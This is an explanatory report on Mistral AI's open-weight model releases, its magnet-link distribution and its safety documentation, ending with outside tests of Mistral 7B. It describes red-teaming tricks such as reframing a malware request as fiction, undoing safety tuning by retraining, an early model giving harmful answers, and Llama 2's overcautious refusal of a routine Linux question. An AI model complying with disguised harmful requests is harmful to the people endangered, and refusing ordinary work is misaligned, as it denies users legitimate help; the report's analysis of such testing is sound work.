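# Mistral AI's open-weight releases and its safety documentation

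## What is Mistral AI, and what is an open-weight release?

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in the spring of 2023. It became known for letting anyone download its models and run them without asking permission, at a time when the best-known American developers kept theirs on their own servers. It now also sells closed models.

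### The company

All three founders came from the research laboratories of big American technology groups. Mensch had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Lample and Lacroix had worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook, where Lample led the development of LLaMA, Meta's most advanced language model at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Generating mania*. Mensch became chief executive, Lample chief scientist and Lacroix chief technology officer. The company's own account, in Mistral's *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, puts its birth in April 2023 and presents it as a reaction to 2022, when the large firms were innovating quickly but also "closing off". (Press reports in mid-June 2023 called the company four weeks old, so the exact start depends on what one counts.)

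On 13 June 2023, eight days after its first employee started, Mistral announced a seed round (a first sale of shares to investors) of €105 million. The venture firm Lightspeed led it, and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the French billionaire Xavier Niel took part. Verdict reported a valuation of $260 million. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. company raises record $113 million just a month after being founded*, noted that the whole team was 12 people, according to a job advert, and that the *Financial Times* expected a first model in early 2024. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, some months earlier than that, on 27 September 2023.

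After its seed round, Mistral raised €385 million in December 2023, €600 million in June 2024, €1.7 billion in September 2025 and €3 billion in September 2026, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that has advised it since its founding. Including the seed round, the total is about €5.8 billion. Samsung Electronics led the latest round, which Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes as the largest equity round any European technology company has completed.

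That round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) called this nearly double the €11.7 billion of a year before, which is accurate but slightly overstates the company's growth. Both figures are "post-money", meaning they include the cash investors had just put in. Without the new €3 billion, the business was worth around €18 billion, a little over 50% more than the 2025 figure.

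Mistral is still small next to its American rivals. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $122 billion early in 2026, according to Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026). In May 2026 Mistral said it had 1,000 employees and was aiming for €1 billion of revenue that year, according to VentureBeat (2026), although its careers page listed "800+" employees at around the same time. Most of its income comes from businesses and governments. It counts more than 125 large enterprises as customers, including Airbus, HSBC and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, which paid €1.3 billion for an 11 per cent stake in Mistral in 2025.

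### Weights, and where they sit

A language model is a long calculation that uses a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights begin as random values. During training, a program shows the model a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that fragment more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or French case law. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

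A model's weights are stored as a file that can be copied like any other. Mistral 7B has about 7 billion weights, which take up roughly 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a good home computer can run it. Mistral Large 4, which the company presented in October 2026, has 1 trillion weights. They take up about two terabytes at the same precision, and running the model requires a cluster of specialised chips. In 2023, nearly anyone who could download a Mistral model could also run it, but this is no longer true of the largest models.

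An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file containing its weights. Anyone who downloads the file controls their own copy of the model. With most commercial models, the developer keeps the file on its own machines and so keeps control of the model. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, through a chat window or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests.

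| | Downloaded weights | Access through the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it? | Anyone with the file and enough hardware | The developer, and any hosting firm it chooses |
| Who can alter it? | Anyone, through further training | The developer; customers only within the options it offers |
| Who can monitor its use? | Whoever runs that copy; the developer sees nothing | The developer, which can log requests and close accounts |
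| Who can patch it? | The developer can publish a better version, but old copies stay as they were | The developer, once, for every user |
| Who can withdraw it? | Nobody, once copies have spread | The developer, at any moment |

The columns describe ways of reaching a model, and the same model can appear in both. Mistral sells access to models on its own servers, where it sets rate limits and promises paying customers a level of service. A customer who uses an open-weight model there is as visible to Mistral as a ChatGPT user is to OpenAI, but Mistral has no such view of people who download the weights instead. In an arrangement between these two, Mistral installs a model on a client's own machines under contract. The bank BNP Paribas runs Mistral models this way to meet its security rules, and it can do so whether or not the weights are public.

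Anthropic, an American rival of Mistral, provided an example of the last row of the table in June 2026. The Trump administration had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using two of its strongest models, and Anthropic complied by temporarily switching both off, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral expands Singapore operations with science hub to tap demand*. For anyone worried mainly about misuse, the ability to switch a model off is an effective safeguard. For a European hospital or ministry that had built something on those models, the same power led to an outage decided in Washington. The two views agree on the facts but differ on whom to trust with that power. Mistral has made the second view the core of its sales argument: when it announced Mistral Large 4, it said that companies and states should not have to depend on a supplier of closed models that could arbitrarily switch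 off their cyber-defences.

### Open weights and open source

Newspapers and Mistral's own executives often call these models "open source". In ordinary software, the term means that the human-readable code is public, so anyone can study it, change it and rebuild the program. Published weights are more like a finished program than its source code. People can run them, but they do not show what went into them. However, weights are much easier to modify than a finished program. A few hours of further training on new examples can change how a small model behaves, even without the original training data.

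The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few well-known models meet it. Mistral at first seemed to promise that degree of openness. In June 2023, SiliconANGLE reported the company as saying that all its models and training datasets would be open, partly because publicly available data would spare it legal trouble. The company then released Mistral 7B with its weights and the code to run it, but not the training data. By September 2026 it was using the more exact term "open-weight" in the title of its funding announcement.

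A safety researcher who has a model's weights can retrain it, inspect its internal values as it runs, and query it thousands of times while paying only for hardware. A closed model's customers cannot freely do any of these things. Without the training data, however, the researcher still cannot check whether it included private medical records or the answers to tests on which the developer later reported good scores.

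The licence determines what people may legally do with the file. A permissive licence allows nearly any use, including commercial use. Mistral released Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence common in ordinary software, so a start-up can build the model into a paid customer-service product without paying Mistral. Apache 2.0 requires little beyond keeping the legal notices with each copy, and the rights it grants are irrevocable. Other licences let people download the weights for research but forbid commercial use. Someone who means to commit a crime with a model will presumably ignore these terms, so licences mostly affect what law-abiding companies do.

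### From base model to instruct model

The training described above yields a base model, which only continues text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well answer "Paris", but it may also continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of quiz questions look like that. To make a model that behaves like an assistant, developers train the base model further on examples of instructions followed by good responses. The resulting instruct model treats the question as a request and answers it. Mistral published Mistral 7B in both forms.

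Safety tuning teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A developer can train a model to follow instructions without this step, but the model will then tend to help with any request. In the simplest version of safety tuning, staff write or collect dangerous requests, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs. If one example pairs a request for pipe bomb instructions with a short refusal, the training makes the model more likely to refuse that request. The developer hopes it will also make the model more likely to refuse similar requests that are not in the training data.

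Safety tuning adjusts a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training. This is the main technical reason critics doubt that safety tuning protects much in an open-weight model. It still affects how the model behaves for the many people who never alter it, and how much effort others must spend to undo it.

Companies that run a model on their own servers usually also add separate filters that check what users type and what the model writes, and block some of it. Those filters are not in the weights, so someone who downloads the model gets no filters unless they set up their own.

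### How people measure and report this

The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of a set of harmful requests that a model declines. If testers send 200 such requests and the model declines 150, its refusal rate is 75 per cent. The figure is easy to misread because it depends on which requests the testers chose and on who judges whether a vague answer counts as a refusal. It also measures a model's willingness to help but not its ability. A weak model that accepts a request for a nerve-agent recipe and then writes nonsense scores worse than a strong one that declines, though neither has provided a usable recipe. A model can also get a perfect score by refusing too much, for instance by declining to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, so good tests include harmless requests that sound alarming.

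In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully. A tester might ask for working malware, get a refusal, and then ask for the same code as a prop in a thriller. If the model complies the second time, the tester records the trick, and the developer can add similar examples to the safety tuning. A thorough red team for an open-weight model would also retrain it to remove its refusals and see what it can then do, since outsiders will be able to do the same. Testing before release matters more for these models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

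When developers report such results, they do so in a model card, a document that describes the model's design, intended uses, test results and limits. The card for a translation model might report tests on news articles in six languages and include a warning against using the model for medical leaflets. There is no fixed rule for how much a card must contain. Some include many pages of safety tests, and others give little more than a download command and a few benchmark scores. If a card has no safety results, readers cannot tell from it alone whether the developer ran no tests or ran them and did not publish the results.

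### Iterative deployment

Iterative deployment means releasing systems early and in steps, so that the developer can find and correct problems while they are small, before the next, more capable system arrives. OpenAI has been its best-known advocate. Supporters believe that no lab can foresee everything people will do with a model, so developers can learn things from real users that they could not learn from testing beforehand.

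For this to work, somebody has to notice a problem, the developer has to hear of it and work out a correction, and the correction has to reach the people who use the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls all of these steps, though it may neglect them. Mistral is a useful test because it released models early and often but lacked most of that control. It released its first model less than four months after its first employee started, by posting only a link for file-sharing software, and many more followed. The company never saw most of what people did with the downloaded copies.

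Mensch does not regard this as a weakness. Boursorama quotes him as arguing that only an open ecosystem can guarantee the safety of AI. This is a serious argument, because thousands of outsiders who can examine a model in detail may find faults that the company's own staff would miss, and they can publish them without the company's permission. Faults are harder to correct than to find. If an outsider had found a fault in Mistral 7B a month after its release, Mistral could have removed it from the next version, but it would have remained in every copy of the first.

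## How did the magnet-link releases work?

Mistral could not fix old copies of its models partly because of how it distributed them. It launched its early models by posting a magnet link on X (formerly Twitter), often with no other text. A magnet link identifies a set of files by their fingerprint, and people running BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, can use it to download the files from one another.

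### From a line of text to a working file

An ordinary web link directs a browser to a particular server, and whoever runs that server can replace the file without changing the link. A magnet link doesn't need a server address. *Extension for Peers to Send Metadata Files* (Hazel and Norberg, 2008) defines the format, which requires only an info-hash, a 40-character code. The link for Mistral 7B also contained a display name, "mistral-7B-v0.1", and the addresses of two trackers, servers that keep lists of who is sharing which files.

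A hash is a short code that a program computes from a longer piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the data gives a completely different one. BitTorrent's original version uses a method called SHA1, which turns data of any length into 20 bytes. The 40 characters in the link are those 20 bytes written out.

When someone pastes the link into a BitTorrent program, this happens:

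1. The program sends the info-hash to a tracker, which returns the internet addresses of other users who have the files or want them. If the link names no tracker, the program searches a directory that users' programs maintain among themselves.
2. The program connects to these users, or peers. Both sides send the info-hash of the files they are after. If the two codes differ, they disconnect, according to Cohen (2008), in *The BitTorrent Protocol Specification*.
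3. The link is too short to describe the files, so the program asks its peers for a description. This lists the names and sizes of the files and gives a hash for every piece of them. The program hashes the description and compares the result with the info-hash in the link.
4. The program downloads the pieces from many peers at once, generally in random order, and checks each one against its hash in the description.
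5. It tells its peers about each piece that passes, and begins to send that piece to those who lack it.

One 20-byte code is therefore enough to check a download of any size. Cohen gives 256 kilobytes as the most common piece size. At that size, the 87 gigabytes of Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral's second torrent release, would be split into more than 300,000 pieces. A user who received a damaged piece would only have to download that piece again.

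The fifth step makes BitTorrent well suited to very large files. If 1,000 people download 87 gigabytes from a company's own server, the server has to send 87 terabytes. With BitTorrent, the company needs to send little more than a few complete copies, because the downloaders send each other the rest. This was useful for a start-up, but cost can't have been the main attraction, since Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish and download models, would have hosted the files anyway.

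### Why a correction needs a new link

If Mistral had found a fault in Mistral 7B and changed a single byte of the weights, the piece containing that byte would have had a new hash. The description lists the hashes of all the pieces, so it would have changed too, and so would the info-hash, which is the hash of the description. The result would have been a different torrent with a different link. Programs using the old link would never have connected to peers sharing the corrected files, because the codes they exchange in the second step would not have matched.

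Adding a warning to a text file in the same folder, or renaming the folder, also produces a new info-hash. Mistral would therefore have had to release any correction as a second torrent, and the "v0.1" in the name suggests that the company expected to make more versions. The old torrent would keep working as long as peers kept sharing a full set of pieces.

This rigidity also protects users, because nobody, not even Mistral, can slip altered weights into a torrent under the same link. But the check only shows that the files match the link. It doesn't show what the model will do or who made the link, so people relied on Mistral's account on X to confirm the link's origin.

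### The releases in order

Mistral posted the link to its first model on 27 September 2023 (accounts differ by a day), the same date as its own announcement. One person who found the link created a Hugging Face page for the model, *mistral-7B-v0.1*, saying that Mistral had released it "with no further information". The user could list technical settings, such as the model's 32 layers, but had to guess at the rest. The page cited a post on X for the amount of training data, "potentially, up to 8T tokens" (a token is a word or word fragment). To run the model, it suggested trying the code for Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model from that summer, which was "probably" similar.

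Mistral posted the magnet link to Mixtral 8x7B on Friday 8 December 2023. In *Mixtral of experts*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison described an 87-gigabyte download posted with no context, which he called "a neat marketing trick" that Mistral had used before. The download's name ended in "32kseqlen", indicating that the model could take in 32,000 tokens of text at once. A Reddit user worked out that the model was a mixture of experts, a design that divides part of each layer into groups of weights and uses only some of them for each token. Others read the model's basic layout from technical data stored with the weights.

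Three days later, Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023) gave details missing from the post. It confirmed that the model had eight groups of weights and used two of them per token, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights were active at a time. It gave the licence as Apache 2.0, listed the five languages the model handled, and reported benchmark scores against Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, along with two tests for bias. Mistral released the instruct model the same day, with a note on moderation saying that unless a prompt restrains it, the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given". A paper followed in January 2024.

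Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B the same way in April 2024, as a 281-gigabyte download. In *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, Willison now called the bare link Mistral's "standard operating procedure", and his only source for the length of text the model accepted was rumours on Twitter. Schwartz (2024), in *Mistral AI Floats New Mixtral 8x22B Generative AI Model*, reported that it had 176 billion parameters, evidently by multiplying eight by 22. That is too high, because the groups share some of their weights. The same calculation for the earlier Mixtral gives 56 billion instead of 46.7 billion. At two bytes per weight, a 281-gigabyte download holds about 140 billion weights. Mistral published its own write-up about a week after the link.

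Mistral used the method at least twice more. On 11 September 2024 it posted a link to Pixtral 12B, its first model that could read images as well as text. Willison's *Pixtral 12B* (2024) described the link as "otherwise unlabeled", but Mistral presented the model the same day at an event in San Francisco, and its head of developer relations answered questions on X. VentureBeat's *Pixtral 12B is here* noted that official details, including the training data, were still missing. Mistral AI published *Announcing Pixtral 12B* (2024) six days after posting the link.

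This delay disappeared with Mistral Small 3, released on 30 January 2025. AINews' *Mistral Small 3 24B and Tulu 3 405B* (2025) described it as released by "trademark magnet link, but thankfully also blogpost", and Mistral AI's post, *Mistral Small 3* (2025), is dated the same day. Users also did not have to write their own code to run the model, because it was already available through Ollama, a popular program for running models on a home computer (Willison, *Mistral Small 3*, 2025).

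| Model | Magnet link | Size of the weights | Mistral's write-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | about 14 GB | same day |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 December 2023 | 87 GB | 3 days later |
| Mixtral 8x22B | about 10 April 2024 | 281 GB | about a week later |
| Pixtral 12B | 11 September 2024 | about 25 GB | 6 days later |
| Mistral Small 3 | 30 January 2025 | about 47 GB | same day |

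It is unclear when Mistral stopped posting magnet links, or whether it decided to stop. Small 3 may just be the last release whose magnet link anyone thought worth mentioning. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), a conventional blog post, presented four models that December, the largest with 675 billion parameters, and a torrent posted alongside it would have attracted little notice.

### How people took it

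Mixtral 8x7B became well known partly because of its timing. Two days earlier, Google had launched Gemini, its rival to OpenAI's GPT-4, with polished demonstration videos, one of which soon drew heavy criticism because Google had edited it to make the model look more capable. VentureBeat (2023) called Mistral's post "the equivalent of a mic drop" and contrasted it with what Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, had described as "an over-rehearsed professional release video". Anyone with a powerful enough machine could test Mixtral that weekend, while viewers of the Gemini video had to take Google's word for what the model could do. The comparison was about presentation, though, and Google documented its model better, publishing a technical report along with Gemini.

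Engineers liked the release. Eric Jang, a robotics executive who had worked at Google, wrote that Mistral was becoming one of his favourite AI brands. Gizmodo's *Buzzy Startup Just Dumps AI Model That Beats GPT-3.5* compared the company to a pirate ship throwing dead weight overboard, and quoted a commentator on X who thought Mistral had understood its audience of engineers and "their cultural erogenous zones". Jay Scambler, an advocate of open-source AI, told VentureBeat that the release had generated a lot of buzz, "which I think is the point".

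Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, praised Mistral's speed but doubted that anyone should encourage torrent releases. Hugging Face's standard software could not yet run Mixtral's design on the weekend of 9 and 10 December, so volunteers posted converted copies of the model with their own code. To use these copies, people had to switch on a setting that lets code from a model's page run on their computer, and anyone wanting to do harm could have hidden something malicious in that code. The hash in Mistral's link could not be used to check the copies, because it covered only the original files and even an honest conversion changes the hash. Lambert reported no actual attack. Mistral could have avoided most of the risk by publishing the code on the same day as the weights, as it more or less did with Small 3.

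Lambert also suggested a reason for Mistral's speed, which he admired. Mistral had released two models since Llama 2, while Meta had almost certainly finished training the Llama 3 base model and, he believed, was still running safety experiments on it. If he was right, Mistral was faster partly because it skipped or shortened safety work that Meta was doing before release. But he was guessing about Meta, and Mistral's small team and efficient designs could explain much of the difference.

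### A torrent beside an ordinary download

Developers usually publish open weights on Hugging Face. Mistral AI's page there for *Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501*, the instruct version of Small 3, includes the weights, a model card, a licence label, a suggested system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and a tab where users can report problems. The page's history lists 54 changes, and Mistral was still editing the card around six months after it uploaded the files. If someone had discovered a dangerous flaw in that time, Mistral could have put a warning at the top of the card, where later visitors could have read it.

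A torrent has no such page. The post on X partly serves the purpose, but people share the link without the post, and the files in the torrent can't be changed. Outsiders made their own pages within hours, so the first public pages for Mistral 7B and Pixtral were unofficial. Mistral also put its models on Hugging Face, in Mixtral's case on the Monday after the link, so most users went without an official page for a few days at most. But that was when interest was highest and people knew least about the model.

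The other difference is that Hugging Face hosts the page and can take it down. If a model turned out to contain stolen medical records, Hugging Face could remove the page, at Mistral's request or against its wishes, and a court would know whom to order to do so. With a torrent, Mistral could delete its post and stop sharing the files, but other users could keep sharing them. An authority would have to pursue those users one by one or go after the trackers, and torrents can work without trackers.

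A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whether through BitTorrent or from a website, because neither has a command that deletes files on other people's computers. Publishing only on Hugging Face would therefore not have let Mistral recall its first model after outsiders reported, within days, that it gave harmful answers. Criticism of the magnet link on this point applies to any release of open weights.

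Mistral has since retired some of these models from its own servers. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.0* (2025) gives 30 November 2025 as the model's retirement date and directs customers to Small 4. The weights of the instruct version were still on Hugging Face in March 2026, under the same Apache licence. A torrent is more likely to be lost through neglect than through a decision by Mistral. The magnet link stops working when the last peers with a full set of pieces stop sharing, although everyone who finished the download still has the model.

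## How much safety tuning did the models get?

Nobody could recall or patch the model files once people had downloaded them, so any built-in protection had to be trained into the weights before release. As far as Mistral's own publications show, it did little of this training. It relied for refusals first on a short, optional system prompt and later on separate filters.

### A prompt in place of trained refusals

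According to *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the company made the instruct version of its first model by fine-tuning the base model on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, with no data of its own and no special techniques. *Mistral 7B* calls the result "a simple and preliminary demonstration" of how easily others could adapt the model.

It was a good assistant for its size. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions that another AI model marks out of ten, it scored 6.84, against 6.65 for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. On a public website where people picked the better of two anonymous answers, they chose Mistral's 5,020 times and Llama's 4,143 times.

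The paper describes no training step aimed at refusals, though the model probably learned to refuse some requests anyway, because public instruction datasets often contain refusals. For companies that want a more cautious model, it offers a four-sentence system prompt that begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. An instruct model tends to follow these instructions as it would a user's, and to decline requests that conflict with them. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so a company building a homework helper can include it, and anyone who doesn't want it can leave it out without any technical skill.

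Jiang and colleagues tested the prompt on 175 unsafe requests, and the model declined all of them. They also measured how much the prompt lowered the MT-Bench score and compared it with the longer system prompt Meta wrote for Llama 2.

| Mistral 7B Instruct with | MT-Bench score | Share of 175 unsafe requests declined |
|---|---|---|
| no system prompt | 6.84 | no figure |
| Llama 2's system prompt | 6.38 | no figure |
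| Mistral's system prompt | 6.58 | 100% |

Mistral's prompt lowered the model's score by 0.26 points, and Meta's lowered it by 0.46. Scores varied by only about 0.05 to 0.07 between runs, so the difference is real. With Mistral's prompt, the model scored 6.58, slightly below Llama 2 13B Chat's 6.65. It beat Llama in the paper's comparison of chat models, but that comparison used it without guardrails.

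The paper also gives an example of excessive caution. When asked how to kill a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program, Llama 2 with its system prompt declined on ethical grounds. Mistral 7B with its own prompt explained the command. Both answered correctly without system prompts. Mistral picked this one question, so it shows that the problem exists but not how often either model has it.

### What 175 requests can show

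The 175 requests were not a random sample of all harmful requests. Even if they had been, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 170 harmful answers to 10,000 harmful requests. Mistral AI's documentation page *Moderation* describes a similar test on requests "kindly provided by the community" that deliberately asked for forbidden content. A model can refuse every blunt request of this kind and still answer many disguised ones.

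The bigger gap is in the first row of the table, which gives no refusal rate for the model without the prompt, so readers can't tell how much of the 100 per cent came from the prompt. The prompt was a small improvement if the bare model already declined 90 per cent, but if it declined only 10 per cent, nearly all the safety depended on four optional sentences. The missing figures also weaken the claim that the prompt lets users choose a balance between usefulness and caution, because Jiang and colleagues measured usefulness in all three settings and caution in only one.

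Mistral seems to have had the answers needed to fill this gap. In *On-demand answers available?*, the Hugging Face user Quetzalcoatl-homotopy quoted a line from Mistral's documentation that offered, "on demand", the model's answers with and without the prompt, because some of them might upset readers. The user asked how to get them. By then, outsiders had begun testing the model without the prompt themselves.

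### The model as its own filter

Jiang and colleagues also proposed using Mistral 7B Instruct for content moderation. A developer instructs the model to classify a message, or one of its own answers, as acceptable or as belonging to one of three groups: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine or law.

On a test set of ordinary and hostile prompts that Mistral assembled by hand, this filter had a precision of 99.4 per cent and a recall of 95.6 per cent. Jiang and colleagues counted the acceptable prompts as positives, so 99.4 per cent of the prompts the filter let through were acceptable, and it wrongly stopped 4.4 per cent of the acceptable prompts.

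Mistral called the test set balanced. If that means equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the filter missed only about six of every 1,000 harmful ones, which is very good. A real service has a different mix. If 100 of every 10,000 messages were harmful, the filter would stop about 99 of them, but it would also stop about 436 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about four in five blocked messages would be harmless. At that rate, a shop's customer-service bot would annoy many customers, and its owner would be tempted to turn the filter off. These estimates also assume that real harmful messages resemble the ones Mistral collected, and Mistral published neither the collection nor its size.

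### Mixtral and preference training

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, trained Mixtral 8x7B's instruct version on example instructions and responses, as with Mistral 7B, and then added a second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example consists of a request and two answers, one of which a person or another model has judged to be better.

DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before this stage. Let G be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better answer, and B the same for the worse answer. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

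−log σ(β(G − B))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start G and B are both zero and the expression equals about 0.69. It shrinks as the better answer gains on the worse one.

Nothing in this formula concerns safety. The model learns to refuse a request for a bomb recipe if the preferred answer in the training pairs is a refusal, but pairs that only reward clearer explanations teach it to explain clearly. What the model learns about safety therefore depends on what was in the pairs, which the paper describes only as "a paired feedback dataset".

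In *Mixtral of experts*, its December 2023 announcement, Mistral AI wrote that it had optimised the model for "careful instruction following". It advised developers who needed strong moderation to use a prompt or "a proper preference tuning", and warned that the model would otherwise follow any instruction. Mixtral Instruct had already been through preference tuning, so the advice makes sense only if that round had aimed at something other than moderation, which the warning also suggests.

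The Mixtral paper reports no refusal rate. It includes two bias tests, which Mistral ran to find flaws that later training could correct. On BBQ, a set of questions written to expose social prejudices, Mixtral answered 56.0 per cent correctly and Llama 2 70B answered 51.5 per cent. Mistral credits the instruct model with reduced bias in the introduction, but describes the results as measurements of the base model in the section that presents them. The bias tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as help with a phishing email.

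### Who should do the moderating?

These choices imply that Mistral's role is to supply a capable model that follows instructions, while the company building a product on it decides what the product should refuse. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains this reasoning most fully. It argues that the same content can be fine in a tool for cybersecurity researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform, so there is no single "correct" list of harms for a developer to build in.

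This argument has considerable merit. Refusals trained into the weights apply to everyone, and a model that won't discuss overdoses is useless to a poison-control centre. The company running the service knows its users and has a reputation to protect. The Linux example also shows that general caution can interfere with ordinary work.

But the argument assumes that someone other than the user deploys the model. A person who runs Mixtral on a home computer fills both roles, and will not install a filter to block their own requests. The argument also works best for content whose harm depends on context, such as medical advice or violence in fiction. Very few legitimate services need a model to write instructions for making a nerve agent. A developer could train the model to refuse a short list of such requests and leave the rest to its customers.

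Removing refusals by retraining a model takes more effort than leaving out a system prompt, though Mistral's defenders can reply that anyone with open weights can do it. Nobody has good numbers on how many would-be misusers are too lazy or unskilled to retrain a model or find a retrained copy, so it is unclear how much this difference matters.

Mistral's approach varied across its products. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Mistral Small*, for an early closed model with different licence terms from the later Small 3, advertised "efficient guardrails baked in the model" and an optional safe mode. The entry is marketing copy with no test results, but it suggests that Mistral or Microsoft expected business customers to want some built-in refusals, even from a hosted model.

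### From the safe prompt to a moderation service

Mistral offered the system prompt as a setting called `safe_prompt` to customers who used its models through its own servers. The setting was off by default. Switching it on put the exact four sentences from the 2023 paper in front of every conversation. Mistral's documentation used the much stronger Mistral Large as its example, and claimed that Mistral's models declined every hostile request the company had tried with the prompt on. This time Mistral didn't say how many requests it had tried, and it again gave no refusal rate for the models without the prompt.

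Mistral launched a separate filter on 7 November 2024. It made the filter by training Ministral 8B, one of its small models, to sort text into nine categories. The training data covered 11 languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) calls "system level guardrails" critical to protecting the products that customers build, and says the service already moderated Le Chat, Mistral's own chat assistant.

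A developer sends the service either a text or a conversation. In a conversation, the service judges the last message in light of the earlier ones. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and a yes or no based on thresholds that Mistral chose. In the documentation's example, a message gets 0.999 for violence and threats and less than 0.001 for every other category. The service doesn't block anything itself, so the developer's program has to act on the scores, and it can apply its own thresholds.

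Four of the nine categories covered health, financial and legal advice, and personal data, which are mostly liability and privacy concerns. Weapons, explosives, fraud and drug trafficking fell under one category, "dangerous and criminal content", so a developer could not use the scores alone to be strict about explosives but relaxed about questions on fraud.

Mistral's documentation gives a precision of 0.8 to 0.9 and a recall of 0.7 to 0.99, depending on the category. The positives are presumably the harmful messages, so 10 to 20 of every 100 messages the service flags are harmless, and it misses 1 to 30 of every 100 harmful ones. The 2023 figures use the opposite convention, so the two sets can't be compared directly. Missing 30 per cent would be tolerable for unrequested financial tips, for example, but serious for self-harm. The documentation doesn't match the figures to categories, though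 a chart in the announcement breaks performance down by category. All these results come from Mistral's internal test set, which outsiders cannot examine.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), dated 1 March, describes a newer, free moderation model that can read much longer conversations, detects jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), and scores dangerous and criminal content separately. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* now tells customers to stop using the safe prompt and use "Custom Guardrails" instead.

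With Custom Guardrails, a developer lists categories and thresholds in each request, and Mistral's servers reject the request if a score exceeds its threshold. The developer can switch off any category and choose whether to let messages through when the filter breaks down. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* specifies that these checks run only on the model's input. The guardrail therefore won't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question, and the developer would have to send the answer to the moderation service separately.

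The moderation service ran on Mistral's servers, so a hospital using a downloadable model to keep its records in-house would have had to send its messages to Mistral for checking or use another developer's filter. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight filter with 3 billion parameters that runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Shieldstral lets the deployer write each rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, instead of relying on fixed categories. The model's probability of answering "yes" is the score. To teach it to follow unfamiliar rules, Mistral had another model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a very similar one. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats open filters up to seven times its size on examples held out of training. The design closely fits Mistral's view of moderation,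 since the deployer now defines even what counts as harm.

### The larger models of 2025 and 2026

Before Mistral Large 4's cyber refusals in October 2026, Mistral said very little about refusals when it released its larger open-weight models. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the model card from December 2025, lists three limitations: specialised reasoning models can outperform the model, it can lag behind models built for images, and its size makes it hard to run. None concerns harmful output. Mistral recommends a clear system prompt that explains the setting and the available tools, and promises that the model will follow it closely. Apart from the Apache licence, the card's only condition on use is that users must not violate other people's rights.

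Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) doesn't mention safety tuning either. It invites customers to train the model further for their own tasks and directs them elsewhere for technical documentation. The chip maker NVIDIA also distributes the model, and its *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* tells companies that build the model into their systems to run additional tests on data from their own use case before they deploy it.

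This doesn't prove that Mistral skipped refusal training for these models, but the publications don't report a refusal rate, so a careful deployer has to measure it.

The card for Medium 3.5, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, follows the same pattern, with detailed advice on settings, several code examples and an offer of tools for further training, but no safety results and no suggestion to add a filter. The same model powers Le Chat, where Mistral has used its own moderation service since 2024.

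## What did outside tests and recorded misuse show?

Mistral published no figures on how its first model handled harmful requests without the optional safety prompt, so outsiders tested this themselves. The first results appeared within days of the model's release in September 2023.

### The 178 questions

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled 178 questions and Mistral 7B's answers, and posted on X about what the model would say. The news site 404 Media then ran its own tests. According to its article *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions*, the model readily discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing and ways to bring back racial segregation, and gave instructions for suicide, murder and obtaining illegal drugs.

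The model's refusals followed no clear pattern. It explained how to attack a stranger, but it declined a question about beating a spouse and suggested a therapist, then answered one about killing a spouse. When a question assumed that universities should exclude one minority, the model explained why that was wrong, yet it gave reasons in favour of ethnic cleansing in a past war. This might happen if its few refusals came by accident from public training data that covered only some topics and phrasings.

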